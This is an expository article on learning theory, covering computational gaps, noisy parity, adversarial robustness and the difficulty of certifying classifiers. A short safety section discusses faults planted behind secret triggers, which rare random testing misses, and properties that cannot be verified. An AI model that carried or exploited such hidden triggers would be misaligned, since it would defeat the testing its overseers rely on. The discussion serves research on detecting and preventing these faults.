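# Safety properties that are learnable in principle but computationally hard to train

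## What it means for a property to exist but be hard to train

Training a machine-learning system means searching a large family of possible programs for one that does well on a set of examples. The search can fail even when the family contains a good program. There may be too few examples to identify it, or every known method of finding it may take too long for any computer to finish. A task has a computational gap when the data are sufficient to identify a good program but no efficient algorithm can find it.

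Theorists have studied the gap between what can be learned in principle and what can be learned with feasible computation since the 1980s. AI safety researchers came to the subject through image classifiers, which sort photographs with high accuracy but fail when someone changes a picture too slightly for a human to notice. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked whether computational limits might cause these failures, and showed that for at least one artificial task they plausibly do. If such limits can prevent training from producing robustness, they may also prevent it from producing other properties that people want from AI systems, such as freedom from hidden bad behaviour, or honesty on questions that nobody can easily check.

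### Learning from random examples

A classifier is a function $h$ that takes an input, such as an image or a string of bits, and returns a label. Two labels, 0 and 1, are enough for the theory. The standard account of how a computer might learn one is the "probably approximately correct" model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984 and whose later history Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys. There is a correct classifier $f$. The learner does not know $f$, but does know a family of classifiers that contains it. The learner receives examples, which are pairs $(x, f(x))$ whose inputs come independently from some unknown distribution $D$, and returns a classifier $h$. The ordinary error of $h$ is the chance that it mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution:

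$$\mathrm{err}(h) = \Pr_{X \sim D}[\,h(X) \neq f(X)\,].$$

Learning succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this error is at most a small tolerance $\alpha$. Servedio explains that the model requires only approximate correctness because ruling out every rare "corner case" could mean seeing every possible input. Success need only be probable, since the sample might by chance be highly unrepresentative.

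The learner pays in examples and in computing time, and the two bills can differ enormously. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to identify a good classifier, whatever the computing time. A short argument bounds it. A classifier with error above $\alpha$ agrees with $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\alpha m}$. If the family has $N$ members, the chance that any bad one agrees with the whole sample is at most $N e^{-\alpha m}$, and this falls below $\delta$ once

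$$m \geq \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha}.$$

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of $N$. For a family of $2^{1000}$ classifiers, with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, about 70,000 examples are enough. Any classifier in the family that fits such a sample will almost certainly be accurate enough. But the argument doesn't show how to find one, and checking every classifier in the family would take $2^{1000}$ steps.

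Many families are infinite, and for them the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces $\ln N$. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules "label 1 if the number is at least $t$", with one rule for each $t$, has VC dimension 1, because it can give a single number either label but can never label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. For straight lines dividing a plane, the VC dimension is 3. The number of examples needed for a given ordinary error grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

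Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$. At $n = 1000$, $n^3$ steps is a billion, which takes a computer a few seconds, whereas $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. This definition is only a rough guide to what is practical, since an algorithm that takes $n^{50}$ steps counts as efficient but is too slow to use, and an exponential search is practical when $n$ is 30.

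### Ordinary error and robust error

A perturbation is a bounded change to an input, chosen by an adversary to cause a mistake. Write $z$ for the change, $\lVert z \rVert$ for its size and $\varepsilon$ for the largest size allowed. The robust error of $h$ is the probability that some allowed perturbation of a random input produces a wrong label:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\varepsilon}(h) = \Pr_{X \sim D}[\,\exists z,\ \lVert z \rVert \leq \varepsilon,\ h(X+z) \neq f(X)\,].$$

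When $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the ordinary error. Some papers compare $h(X+z)$ with $f(X+z)$ instead, which is equivalent if no allowed perturbation changes the true label. A classifier is robust if its robust error is close to zero.

A classifier can have zero ordinary error and 100% robust error. Suppose an input has 101 bits, each of which repeats the label. A classifier that reads only the first bit makes no mistakes on unperturbed data, but an adversary who may flip a single bit can make it wrong on every input. A majority vote over all 101 bits makes no mistakes even when the adversary flips 50 of them. The two rules agree on all unperturbed data, so ordinary accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. This example has no computational gap, since anyone who thinks of the majority vote can use it. Robust classifiers have been harder to find for real data. In 2018, as Bubeck and colleagues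 noted, the best available defence correctly classified fewer than half the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, when an adversary could shift pixel values by on the order of a hundredth. Classifiers trained for accuracy alone scored above 95% on the unperturbed images.

### A worked example: the hidden parity

A clean example of a computational gap is learning parity functions, which involves ordinary error and no adversary. Someone picks a secret subset of the positions 1 to $n$. The label of an $n$-bit string is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in the secret positions, and 0 otherwise. There are $2^n$ parity functions, one for each subset. Their VC dimension is at least $n$ because, for any labelling of the $n$ strings with a single 1, some subset produces it. It is no more than $n$ because producing every labelling of $n+1$ strings would take $2^{n+1}$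 different functions.

With clean labels the problem is easy. Let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ is in the secret subset and 0 if not. Each example gives a linear equation in the $s_i$, in arithmetic where $1+1=0$. For $n=4$, suppose the examples are 1000, 1100, 0110 and 0011, all with label 1. The equations are $s_1 = 1$, $s_1+s_2 = 1$, $s_2+s_3 = 1$ and $s_3+s_4 = 1$. Solving them in order gives 1, 0, 1, 0, so the secret positions are the first and third. In general, $n+10$ random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, finds it in about $n^3$ steps. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) makes the same observation.

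Now suppose noise flips each label with probability 10%. For $n=1000$, 3,000 examples are still more than enough to identify the true parity. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) describes the brute-force method, which is to choose the parity that disagrees with the fewest labels. The true parity disagrees with about 300 labels, and almost never with more than 400. Any wrong parity matches the true one on exactly half of all strings, so it disagrees with about 1,500 labels. The chance that a given wrong parity disagrees with 400 or fewer is below $2^{-1300}$. Even with about $2^{1000}$ wrong parities, the chance that any of them does so is below $2^{-300}$.

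Noise breaks elimination because the method adds equations together, and errors accumulate in the sums. If noise flips one label in ten, the sum of $t$ labels is correct with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(0.8)^t$. Ordinary elimination adds up around 500 equations for each unknown, and $0.8^{500}$ is about $10^{-48}$, so the result is practically a random guess. One could instead draw 1,000 equations, solve them as if they had no errors, and check the solution against the remaining data. This works only if all 1,000 labels are correct, which happens about once in $10^{46}$ attempts.

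Recovering the secret from noisy examples is the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN). Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found the best known general attack in 2003. It adds examples together, and *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes how it keeps the number of examples in each sum small. The attack splits the $n$ positions into $\tfrac12 \log n$ blocks and sorts the examples into buckets by their bits in the last block. Within each bucket, it adds one example to all the others, which turns the whole block to zeros. It repeats this block by block until some sum has a single 1 left. The label of that sum is a noisy estimate of whether the corresponding position is secret. For $n=1000$ there are five blocks, so a sum involves at most 32 examples, and the estimate is right with probability about 0.5004. Taking the majority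 over a few million such estimates is enough to tell. But each block is about 200 bits long, so there are $2^{200}$ buckets, and the method needs at least that many examples.

In general the attack takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps and as many examples, where the $O$ hides a constant factor. In 2005 Lyubashevsky reduced the number of examples to $n^{1+\gamma}$, for any small constant $\gamma$, by making new examples from random combinations of old ones, but this raised the time to $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. Kothari and colleagues reported in September 2026 that neither result had been improved in more than twenty years. Both algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential time, and both need more data than the three examples per bit that are enough to identify the answer. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) calls LPN "perhaps the most canonical problem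 with a statistical-computational gap" and says researchers often assume these running times are the best possible.

That is an assumption, though, and some assumptions of its type failed in 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be true. In November the company reported a fast quantum attack on some lattice problems, including structured versions of "learning with errors", a close relative of LPN. Neither result affects the claim that matters here, that no polynomial-time algorithm solves LPN. The new 3-SAT algorithm is subexponential, not polynomial, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, records no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers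 on mainstream lattice systems. There was also no practical effect, at least at first. OpenAI announced its own refutation of the hypothesis at about the same time, and Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* shows that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. A true and important result about growth rates can therefore be of no use to an engineer, because it may not apply to inputs of any size that could exist.

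### Five possible worlds

Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible explanations for why trained classifiers lack robustness, and later work added another. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) arranged these explanations as five worlds in which a learning task might lie.

1. No robust classifier exists. Fawzi and colleagues described a mathematical model of images with this feature. People, however, recognise real images quite robustly, which suggests that natural tasks lie elsewhere.
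2. Robust classifiers exist, but all of them take too long to run. Even someone who had the right classifier written down could not use it.
3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too many examples. Schmidt and colleagues studied two well-separated clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, where a single example suffices for ordinary accuracy and robustness takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$.
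4. An efficient robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples identifies it, but training takes too long.
5. Efficient robust classifiers exist, and so does an efficient way to train them from a modest number of examples, though perhaps nobody has discovered it yet.

World 4 is the one with the computational gap, and noisy parity has a similar gap for ordinary error. Theorists have constructed World 4 tasks using cryptography. For tasks they did not construct, such as recognising animals in photographs, the open question is usually whether the task belongs to World 4 or World 5, and experiments are poorly suited to answering it.

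We would expect a failed training run in either world. It shows that one algorithm, with one budget, did not find a robust classifier, whereas a problem belongs to World 4 only if every efficient algorithm would fail, including those nobody has invented. A training run can therefore settle the question only by succeeding. In a case that Bubeck and colleagues discuss, Gilmer and colleagues trained neural networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in high dimension, and found adversarial perturbations near most points. Yet a simple linear model can learn to classify the points robustly by comparing their distance from the centre with a threshold, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the networks' failure that the task was intractable.

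No single fixed task can be hard in the theorists' sense, because some program simply prints out the good classifier. Hardness is a property of a collection of tasks, any one of which the learner might face, and of how the required computation grows with $n$. CIFAR-10 is one dataset of one size, so saying that it lies in World 4 means that it resembles the members of some hard collection in the respects that make them hard. Training runs alone cannot establish that resemblance, however many there are. The evidence for World 4 therefore comes from proofs. According to Bubeck and colleagues, these usually show either that solving the task would also solve a problem widely thought intractable or that every algorithm of some restricted type must fail.

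### Cannot find, does not find, cannot check

The claim that training cannot produce some property may mean that no efficient algorithm can find a model with the property, that gradient descent does not find one, or that nobody can verify whether a given model has it. Gradient descent trains neural networks by making repeated small adjustments that reduce the average error on the data. Writers often treat these three claims as interchangeable, but the example of parity is enough to show that they differ.

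An efficient algorithm can learn clean parity, but gradient descent does not. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm sees only approximate averages over the data, never individual examples, and Bubeck and colleagues count stochastic gradient descent, the version in everyday use, as an SQ algorithm. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so the averages look almost the same whichever parity is the secret one, and an SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find it. Gaussian elimination, which works with individual examples, finds it in $n^3$ steps. According to Bubeck and colleagues, the only problems known to be exponentially hard for SQ algorithms but solvable in polynomial time involve linear equations over finite number systems, as clean parity does. A proof that SQ algorithms fail on some other kind of task is therefore fair evidence, but not proof, that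 all efficient algorithms fail on it too.

The subset behind a noisy parity is hard to find but easy to check. On a few hundred fresh examples, a candidate subset makes mistakes about 10% of the time if it is right and about 50% if it is wrong. Other properties are easy to produce but hard to verify. If we make a very long list of random $n$-bit strings and label each by a coin toss, almost certainly no parity agrees with noticeably more than half of the labels. Kothari and colleagues say they know of no earlier nontrivial algorithm for proving this about a particular list, and theirs takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps.

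The most obvious test cannot rule out a parity that fits the list well. It finds groups of strings that cancel out when added, and checks whether their labels sum to 0 about half the time, as coin tosses would. Random lists pass, but Kothari and colleagues show that a list that some parity fits well can also pass.

Robust error is also hard to measure. One can estimate ordinary error by counting mistakes on fresh examples. But to confirm that a classifier of 1,000-bit strings withstands ten flipped bits on a single input, the direct method is to try about $10^{23}$ variants. If a smaller search finds no damaging perturbation, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak to find one, so training could produce a robust network without anyone being able to tell.

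### Why safety may raise the question more sharply

Accuracy is an average over inputs, so a model can be highly accurate and still make rare mistakes. Many safety requirements, however, cover every input. For example, a system should never help with a certain kind of attack, however the request is worded. Ordinary error concerns a random input. Robust error is stricter, because it concerns a random input and every small change to it. A strict safety requirement is stricter still, because it must hold on every input, with no distribution to average over. The inputs met in use may not resemble the training data, and an adversary will pick ones that do not.

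Random testing gives little protection against rare faults. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a billion. A million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing the fault, and the model's measured accuracy will look the same with or without it. If someone planted the fault to respond to a trigger that only they know, its rarity in testing is no guide to how often it will occur in use. The probably-approximately-correct framework allows a small rate of error, so a proof that a property can be learned efficiently in that framework does not rule out such faults.

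A requirement over every input, however, is often stronger than anyone needs. A failure on an input that nobody could find does no harm, so a guarantee against adversaries with limited computing power might be enough. Prohibitions are also easy to satisfy in isolation. A model that refuses every request never helps with an attack, and building it takes no training. Any computational gap for safety would therefore have to come from requiring both the prohibition and useful behaviour.

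## When robust classifiers can be learned from few examples, and in reasonable time

A computational gap exists only if there is enough data to learn from in principle. It is not obvious that this holds for robustness, because a robust classifier must correctly classify perturbed inputs that are not in the training set. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that if a collection of tasks is not too large and every task in it has a robust classifier, a modest number of examples is enough to identify one.

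### Choosing from a list of candidates

Suppose that every task in the collection has a classifier with robust error at most $\delta$. (Here $\delta$ is an error rate, as in their paper, and no longer the chance that learning fails.) Writing down one such classifier for each task gives a list of $N$ candidates. The learner knows the list but not which task it faces. It measures each candidate's robust error on the sample, separately for the two classes, and returns the candidate whose worse class has the lowest error. With probability at least 2/3, the result has robust error at most $\delta+\delta'$, provided that each class supplies on the order of

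$$n = \frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\ln N$$

examples. Take $\delta = 0.01$, $\delta' = 0.04$ and $N = 2^{1000}$. The fraction is 31.25 and $\ln N$ is about 693, so the formula gives about 22,000 examples, up to a constant factor.

The proof is the counting argument for ordinary error, except that an example counts as a failure if any allowed perturbation of it produces a wrong label. For a fixed candidate, each example still gives a yes-or-no outcome independent of the others, so the failure rate on the sample approaches the true rate as the sample grows. With 50,000 examples, a candidate whose true robust error is 1% will almost certainly fail on fewer than 1.2% of them, while one whose true robust error is 5% or more does so with probability below $2^{-1040}$. Even among $2^{1000}$ candidates with true robust error of 5% or more, the chance that any of them fails on fewer than 1.2%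 of the examples is below $2^{-40}$.

Searching all $2^{1000}$ candidates is still infeasible, and scoring even one of them now requires finding the most damaging perturbation of every example. The same paper shows that, for at least one collection of tasks, every statistical query algorithm requires exponential work.

Few real collections of tasks are finite. Bubeck and colleagues handle infinite ones by choosing a finite number of representative tasks, so that every task in the collection is close to one of them. If a neural network generates the data from random noise, the logarithm of the number of representatives grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers. The bound on the number of examples needed is therefore polynomial, but for a generator with a million weights and ten layers it is in the billions. So the theorem rules out an exponential need for data in such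 cases, but a dataset like CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, could still be too small.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two clouds of points that illustrated World 3, where robustness requires more data than accuracy. In $d$ dimensions, one class scatters around a centre $\theta$ of length $\sqrt d$ and the other around $-\theta$, with a standard deviation of up to about $d^{1/4}$ in each coordinate. The adversary may shift every coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, which is called an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

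For ordinary accuracy, the learner takes its single example $x$ with label $y$ ($+1$ or $-1$) and sets $w = yx$. It labels a new input by the sign of its inner product with $w$, which gives an error of at most 1%. To withstand shifts of a constant size, the learner can average on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ such vectors. No algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error is nearly 50%.

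A numerical example shows why robustness requires more training data. Let $d$ be 10,000, let each coordinate of $\theta$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the noise have standard deviation 5. With one training example, the score of a new input averages 10,000 in favor of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare. But most of $w$ is noise, all of which an adversary can exploit by shifting each coordinate of the input by 0.5. This moves the score by half the sum of the absolute values in $w$, or about 20,000, which changes nearly every prediction. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in $w$ to a fifth. The same attack then moves the score by only about 5,800, and nearly every prediction stays correct.

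A factor of $\sqrt d$ is large, but it is polynomial. For CIFAR-10, whose images consist of 3,072 numbers, it is about 55. Bubeck and colleagues also point out that the hard cases of Schmidt and colleagues amount to about $2^d$ possible tasks, so the theorem Bubeck and colleagues prove guarantees that on the order of $d$ examples are enough to learn a robust classifier.

The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of classifier. In a second model, where every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy. Rounding each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ before classifying removes the difference, because it undoes the adversary's small shifts. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white, Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step to an ordinary network made it nearly as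 robust to moderately strong perturbations as the best networks then known. No such simple step works for CIFAR-10. On that dataset they used adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to fool the current model. The network classified almost all of its perturbed training images correctly, but only 47% of perturbed test images.

### Families with finite VC dimension

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a finite VC dimension is enough to make a family of classifiers robustly learnable, just as it is for ordinary learning. This holds whatever perturbations the adversary may use, but the learner sometimes has to return a classifier from outside the family.

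A simplified version of their construction shows why. Take $3m$ widely separated points, all with the label 1. Each classifier in the family labels every input 1 except for $m$ single inputs, its flaws, which it labels 0. Each flaw lies within the adversary's reach of a different one of the $3m$ points. There is one classifier for every choice of $m$ points, and no two classifiers share a flaw. This family has VC dimension 1. Suppose the data come from only $2m$ of the points. The classifier whose flaws all lie near the other $m$ points is perfectly robust. But a learner that has seen $m$ examples knows at most $m$ of the points the data come from. If it has to pick a member of the family, it must place $m$ flaws near points it has not seen, and the data come from at least half of those unseen points. Its robust error is therefore at least 25% on average.

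The classifier that labels everything 1 is perfectly robust and needs no data. It does not belong to the family, but a majority vote of any three members produces it, because no two of them share a flaw. Since $m$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough for learners that must choose from such families. This is consistent with the theorem about lists of candidates, because the family has about $2^{2.75m}$ members, so the logarithm in that theorem grows with $m$ even though the VC dimension stays at 1.

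The 2019 paper's bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with the VC dimension, whereas ordinary learning needs a number proportional to it. Two 2026 papers closed this gap. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved a linear bound for data that some member of the family fits robustly. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same bound and also covered noisy data. For a family of VC dimension $v$ and a tolerance $\alpha$, robust learning takes on the order of $v/\alpha$ examples without noise and $v/\alpha^2$ with it. Ordinary learning needs as many in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

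Both papers use majority votes. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, the learner takes every subset of the sample, finds a member of the family that is robustly correct on that subset, and lets all the resulting classifiers vote. The proof bounds the errors by leaving out one example at a time and checking whether some perturbation of that example makes the remaining vote wrong. Suppose this happens for $q$ examples. Each of them then has a perturbed input that at least half of the classifiers trained without the example get wrong, while every classifier trained with it gets the input right. A classifier that errs on $r$ of these $q$ inputs must have come from a subset lacking all $r$ examples, and only one subset in $2^r$ does. But many subsets produce many errors, and a family of low VC dimension $v$ can produce only a limited number of error patterns. If $q$ were too large, some pattern with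 many errors would have to come from more subsets than this allows. So $q$ is at most $60v$, however large the sample. For a VC dimension of 10 and 60,000 examples, the vote can fail on at most 600 of the left-out examples, or 1%.

These bounds are consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result for two scattered classes because they compare worst cases. In the worst case, linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions can need on the order of $d$ examples even for ordinary accuracy. Two well-separated classes are an easy case, in which accuracy and robustness both take far fewer examples. On a particular dataset, robustness may therefore still take much more data than accuracy does.

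The computational burden also remained. Voting over all subsets of $m$ examples means training $2^m$ classifiers. A random selection is enough, but the number needed depends on the dual VC dimension, the VC dimension when inputs and classifiers swap roles. For linear classifiers the two dimensions are about equal, but in some families of VC dimension $v$ the dual is $2^{v+1}-1$. Montasser proved that in such families any learner that relies on a subroutine for robust fitting must call it at least that many times, however much data it has. With fewer calls, the learner has at least a one-in-three chance of a robust error above 20%.

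### A task that needs exponentially many examples

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) appears to contradict all this. It describes tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no algorithm can learn a robust classifier without exponentially many examples.

In Prach and Lampert's construction, the first $d-1$ coordinates of an input are random choices of $+1$ or $-1$, and an arbitrary function $\phi$ of these coordinates determines the label. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right unless an adversary sets that coordinate to zero. A robust classifier has to compute $\phi$, but the training sample gives the value of $\phi$ only for the strings of $d-1$ coordinates it contains. For a sample of 50,000, their formula sets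 $d$ at 23, which allows about 4.2 million possible strings. The sample covers about 1% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy stays below 51%.

This does not contradict the earlier theorems because the family is so large. It contains every function of $d-1$ bits, which makes $2^{2^{d-1}}$ candidates, so both the logarithm of that number and the VC dimension are exponential in $d$. Bubeck and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the number of candidates is at most exponential, or that a collection of at most exponential size comes close to covering them all.

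This assumption holds whenever the robust classifier is reasonably compact. There are fewer than $2^{S+1}$ programs of at most $S$ bits, so if one of them is robust, on the order of $S$ examples are enough to find it by exhaustive search. Most functions of 22 bits have no program much shorter than a table of all 4.2 million values. So Prach and Lampert's tasks need exponential data because their robust classifiers are exponentially long. This puts the tasks closer to World 2, where robust classifiers take too much computation to run, than to World 3, where an efficient one exists but there is too little data to learn it. The robustness of human vision suggests that image classifiers need not be that long, but a compact classifier can still be large. A network with a billion 16-bit weights is a program of 16 billion bits, for which the formula gives about 350 billion examples at the error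 rates used above.

Prach and Lampert also looked for signs that a shortage of data limits robustness on real images. They trained networks whose output never changes by more than the input does. If such a network scores the top label far enough above the others, this proves that no small perturbation can change the label. On CIFAR-10, with total computation held constant, each doubling of the training set raised the share of test images with such a proof by about 5 percentage points, reaching about 62% with the full set. If the trend continued, 95% would take roughly seven more doublings, or about 6 million images, but they expect the gains to shrink. They also found that adding computation without adding data helped much less.

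Their other experiments suggest that much of what makes CIFAR-10 easy to classify is, like the tiny last coordinate, too faint for a robust classifier to use. They broke the images down into 3,072 patterns, ranked by how much of the variation between images each accounts for. After they removed the 512 strongest patterns, which account for about 98% of the variation, an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly. The 16 strongest patterns account for 72% of the variation, but using them alone gave only 43% accuracy. Combining those 16 with the weak patterns, and leaving out the middle ones, gave 86% ordinary accuracy and 35% robust accuracy.

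The same networks could fit the training images robustly, so they were large enough for the data they had. This does not rule out obstacles other than a lack of data, because a large network can also memorise the training set for a task with a computational gap, and would then fail on new images in the same way.

### Linear classifiers

Running time often depends on a single subroutine, one that finds a robust fit to a given sample. Montasser notes that if this subroutine is efficient, voting turns it into an efficient robust learner, at least where the dual VC dimension is modest and some member of the family of classifiers fits the data robustly. An efficient subroutine exists for linear classifiers, also called halfspaces because they split the input space in two.

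A halfspace labels $x$ by the sign of its inner product with a weight vector $w$. An adversary who may shift each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ can change that product by up to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst perturbation can be computed directly. If two weight vectors are robustly correct on an example, so is any average of them. The robust solutions therefore form a convex set, and the ellipsoid method can find one in polynomial time. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, proved that this works for a wide range of perturbations, provided that an efficient procedure can recognise which changes are allowed and separate them from the rest. They also gave an efficient algorithm for learning from randomly flipped labels when perturbations are limited in any of the usual $\ell_p$ norms,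 which include Euclidean length ($p=2$) and the largest change to any coordinate ($p=\infty$).

Learning is harder when the noise follows no pattern. The learner must then do nearly as well as the best halfspace whatever the errors look like, which is intractable even without an adversary at test time. According to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), strong barriers remain in several versions of the problem even if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in many dimensions).

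*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) therefore relaxes the goal. Its learner must withstand perturbations 90% as large as those the best halfspace faces, with a robust error at most 10% higher in relative terms, plus a small tolerance. Suppose inputs have $d$ coordinates and size at most 1, and perturbations have size at most $\gamma$. If size is measured in the $\ell_p$ norm for a fixed finite $p \geq 2$, the algorithm takes about $2^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$ steps, times a polynomial. For $\ell_\infty$ it takes about $d^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $d = 1{,}000$, ignoring the polynomial and the constants in the exponents, that is $2^{100}$ steps for finite $p$ and $10^{300}$ for $\ell_\infty$. The obstacle in the $\ell_\infty$ case is time rather than data, because a tolerance of 0.1 requires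 only some millions of examples, up to a constant.

They also proved that no learner restricted to halfspaces could do much better for $\ell_\infty$, but the proof assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, no subexponential algorithm can tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. An algorithm that decides 3-SAT exactly can also tell them apart, so the 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis refutes this stronger hypothesis too. The lower bound may still be true, but this proof no longer supports it. The refutation does not supply a faster way to learn halfspaces, so the difference between the norms remains, but only as a difference between known algorithms. The bound never covered learners that may return other kinds of classifier, a case that *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper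 Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) had already listed as open.

For Gaussian inputs, a recent algorithm suggests that robustness adds little to the running time. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) considers all classifiers for which a random input lies within distance $r$ of the boundary between the labels with probability at most $Kr$, for every $r$. Halfspaces and balls have a constant $K$, and intersections of $m$ halfspaces have $K$ on the order of $\sqrt{\log m}$. Earlier methods fitted a polynomial to the labels and used its sign as the prediction. The resulting classifier could match the accuracy of the best robust classifier, but it might not be robust itself, because the polynomial could oscillate. Checking its robustness directly is computationally intractable in general, because finding the largest value of a polynomial within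 a ball is NP-hard.

Their remedy is to fit a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ with one extra coordinate $a$, which stands for a distance, and to require that $Q$ rises with $a$ at least as fast as it can change with $x$. For any point $x'$ within distance $r$ of $x$, $Q(x',0)$ is then at most $Q(x,r)$, because along the straight line from $(x',0)$ to $(x,r)$ the rise due to $a$ is at least as large as any fall due to $x$. One evaluation therefore gives an upper bound on the polynomial over the whole ball, and the algorithm can approximately enforce the requirement while it fits the data. For an excess error of $\alpha$ and perturbations small enough that $Kr$ is at most about $\alpha$, the running time is roughly $d^{K^2/\alpha^2}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Even $K=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$ give an exponent of around 100. For the full family with boundary constant $K$, this running time matches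 the lower bound for statistical query algorithms that aim only for accuracy. The result holds for noisy labels and does not restrict the learner to the original family.

### Quadratics, conjunctions and certifiable networks

A degree-2 polynomial classifier takes the sign of a quadratic function of the input. Without noise, ordinary learning is easy because each example gives a linear constraint on the unknown coefficients, and linear programming can find a solution. Robust learning adds a constraint for every allowed perturbation of each example. If the quadratic only multiplies different coordinates together and the adversary may shift each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation lies at one of the $2^d$ corners of a cube. Montasser, Goel and colleagues report that Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan proved that finding a robust fit is intractable in this setting even without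 noise, assuming that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all NP problems. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the result as applying to learners that must return a degree-2 classifier.

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) also gives polynomial-time algorithms for robustly learning degree-2 classifiers. The hardness result implies that these algorithms can only provide a weaker guarantee, such as robustness to smaller perturbations than the best quadratic classifier could handle. If perturbations are instead bounded in Euclidean norm, standard methods efficiently find the worst-case value of a quadratic, so the ellipsoid approach for halfspaces can also be used to learn the quadratic's coefficients.

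Monotone conjunctions can be hard to learn robustly because random examples can contain too little information. A monotone conjunction labels a string of $n$ bits 1 if all the bits in a secret set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau et al., 2019) proved that no efficient algorithm can learn these functions robustly from uniformly random strings if the adversary can flip more than about $\log n$ bits. Suppose the secret set has 40 positions. A random string satisfies the conjunction about once in a trillion times, so a million examples will almost certainly all be labeled 0 and reveal almost nothing about the set. But an adversary who can flip 25 bits can usually turn a random string into one that satisfies the conjunction. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that efficient robust learning is possible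 if the adversary can flip at most about $\log n$ bits, because short conjunctions can be learned exactly and for long ones the adversary rarely has enough flips to change the label.

This doesn't contradict the 2026 theorems, even though monotone conjunctions on $n$ bits have a VC dimension of only $n$, because the results use different definitions of robust error. Gourdeau and colleagues compare the classifier's answer on the perturbed string with that string's correct label, which the adversary's flips may have changed. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead use the correct label of the original string. Under this second definition, a classifier that always answers 0 is almost perfectly robust for a 40-position conjunction, so the problem is no longer hard.

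For neural networks, even confirming robustness is hard. Interval analysis, a fast method, starts with the range of each input coordinate and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. Each range contains every value the unit can take, but it is often wider than necessary. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, for example, the method puts $x - x$ between $-1$ and 1, although it is always 0. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) gives an example of two networks that compute the same function, with values between 0 and 1. Interval analysis finds that range for one network but gives 0 to 1.5 for the other. The paper also gives the first proof that there are accurate networks whose robustness interval analysis can confirm.

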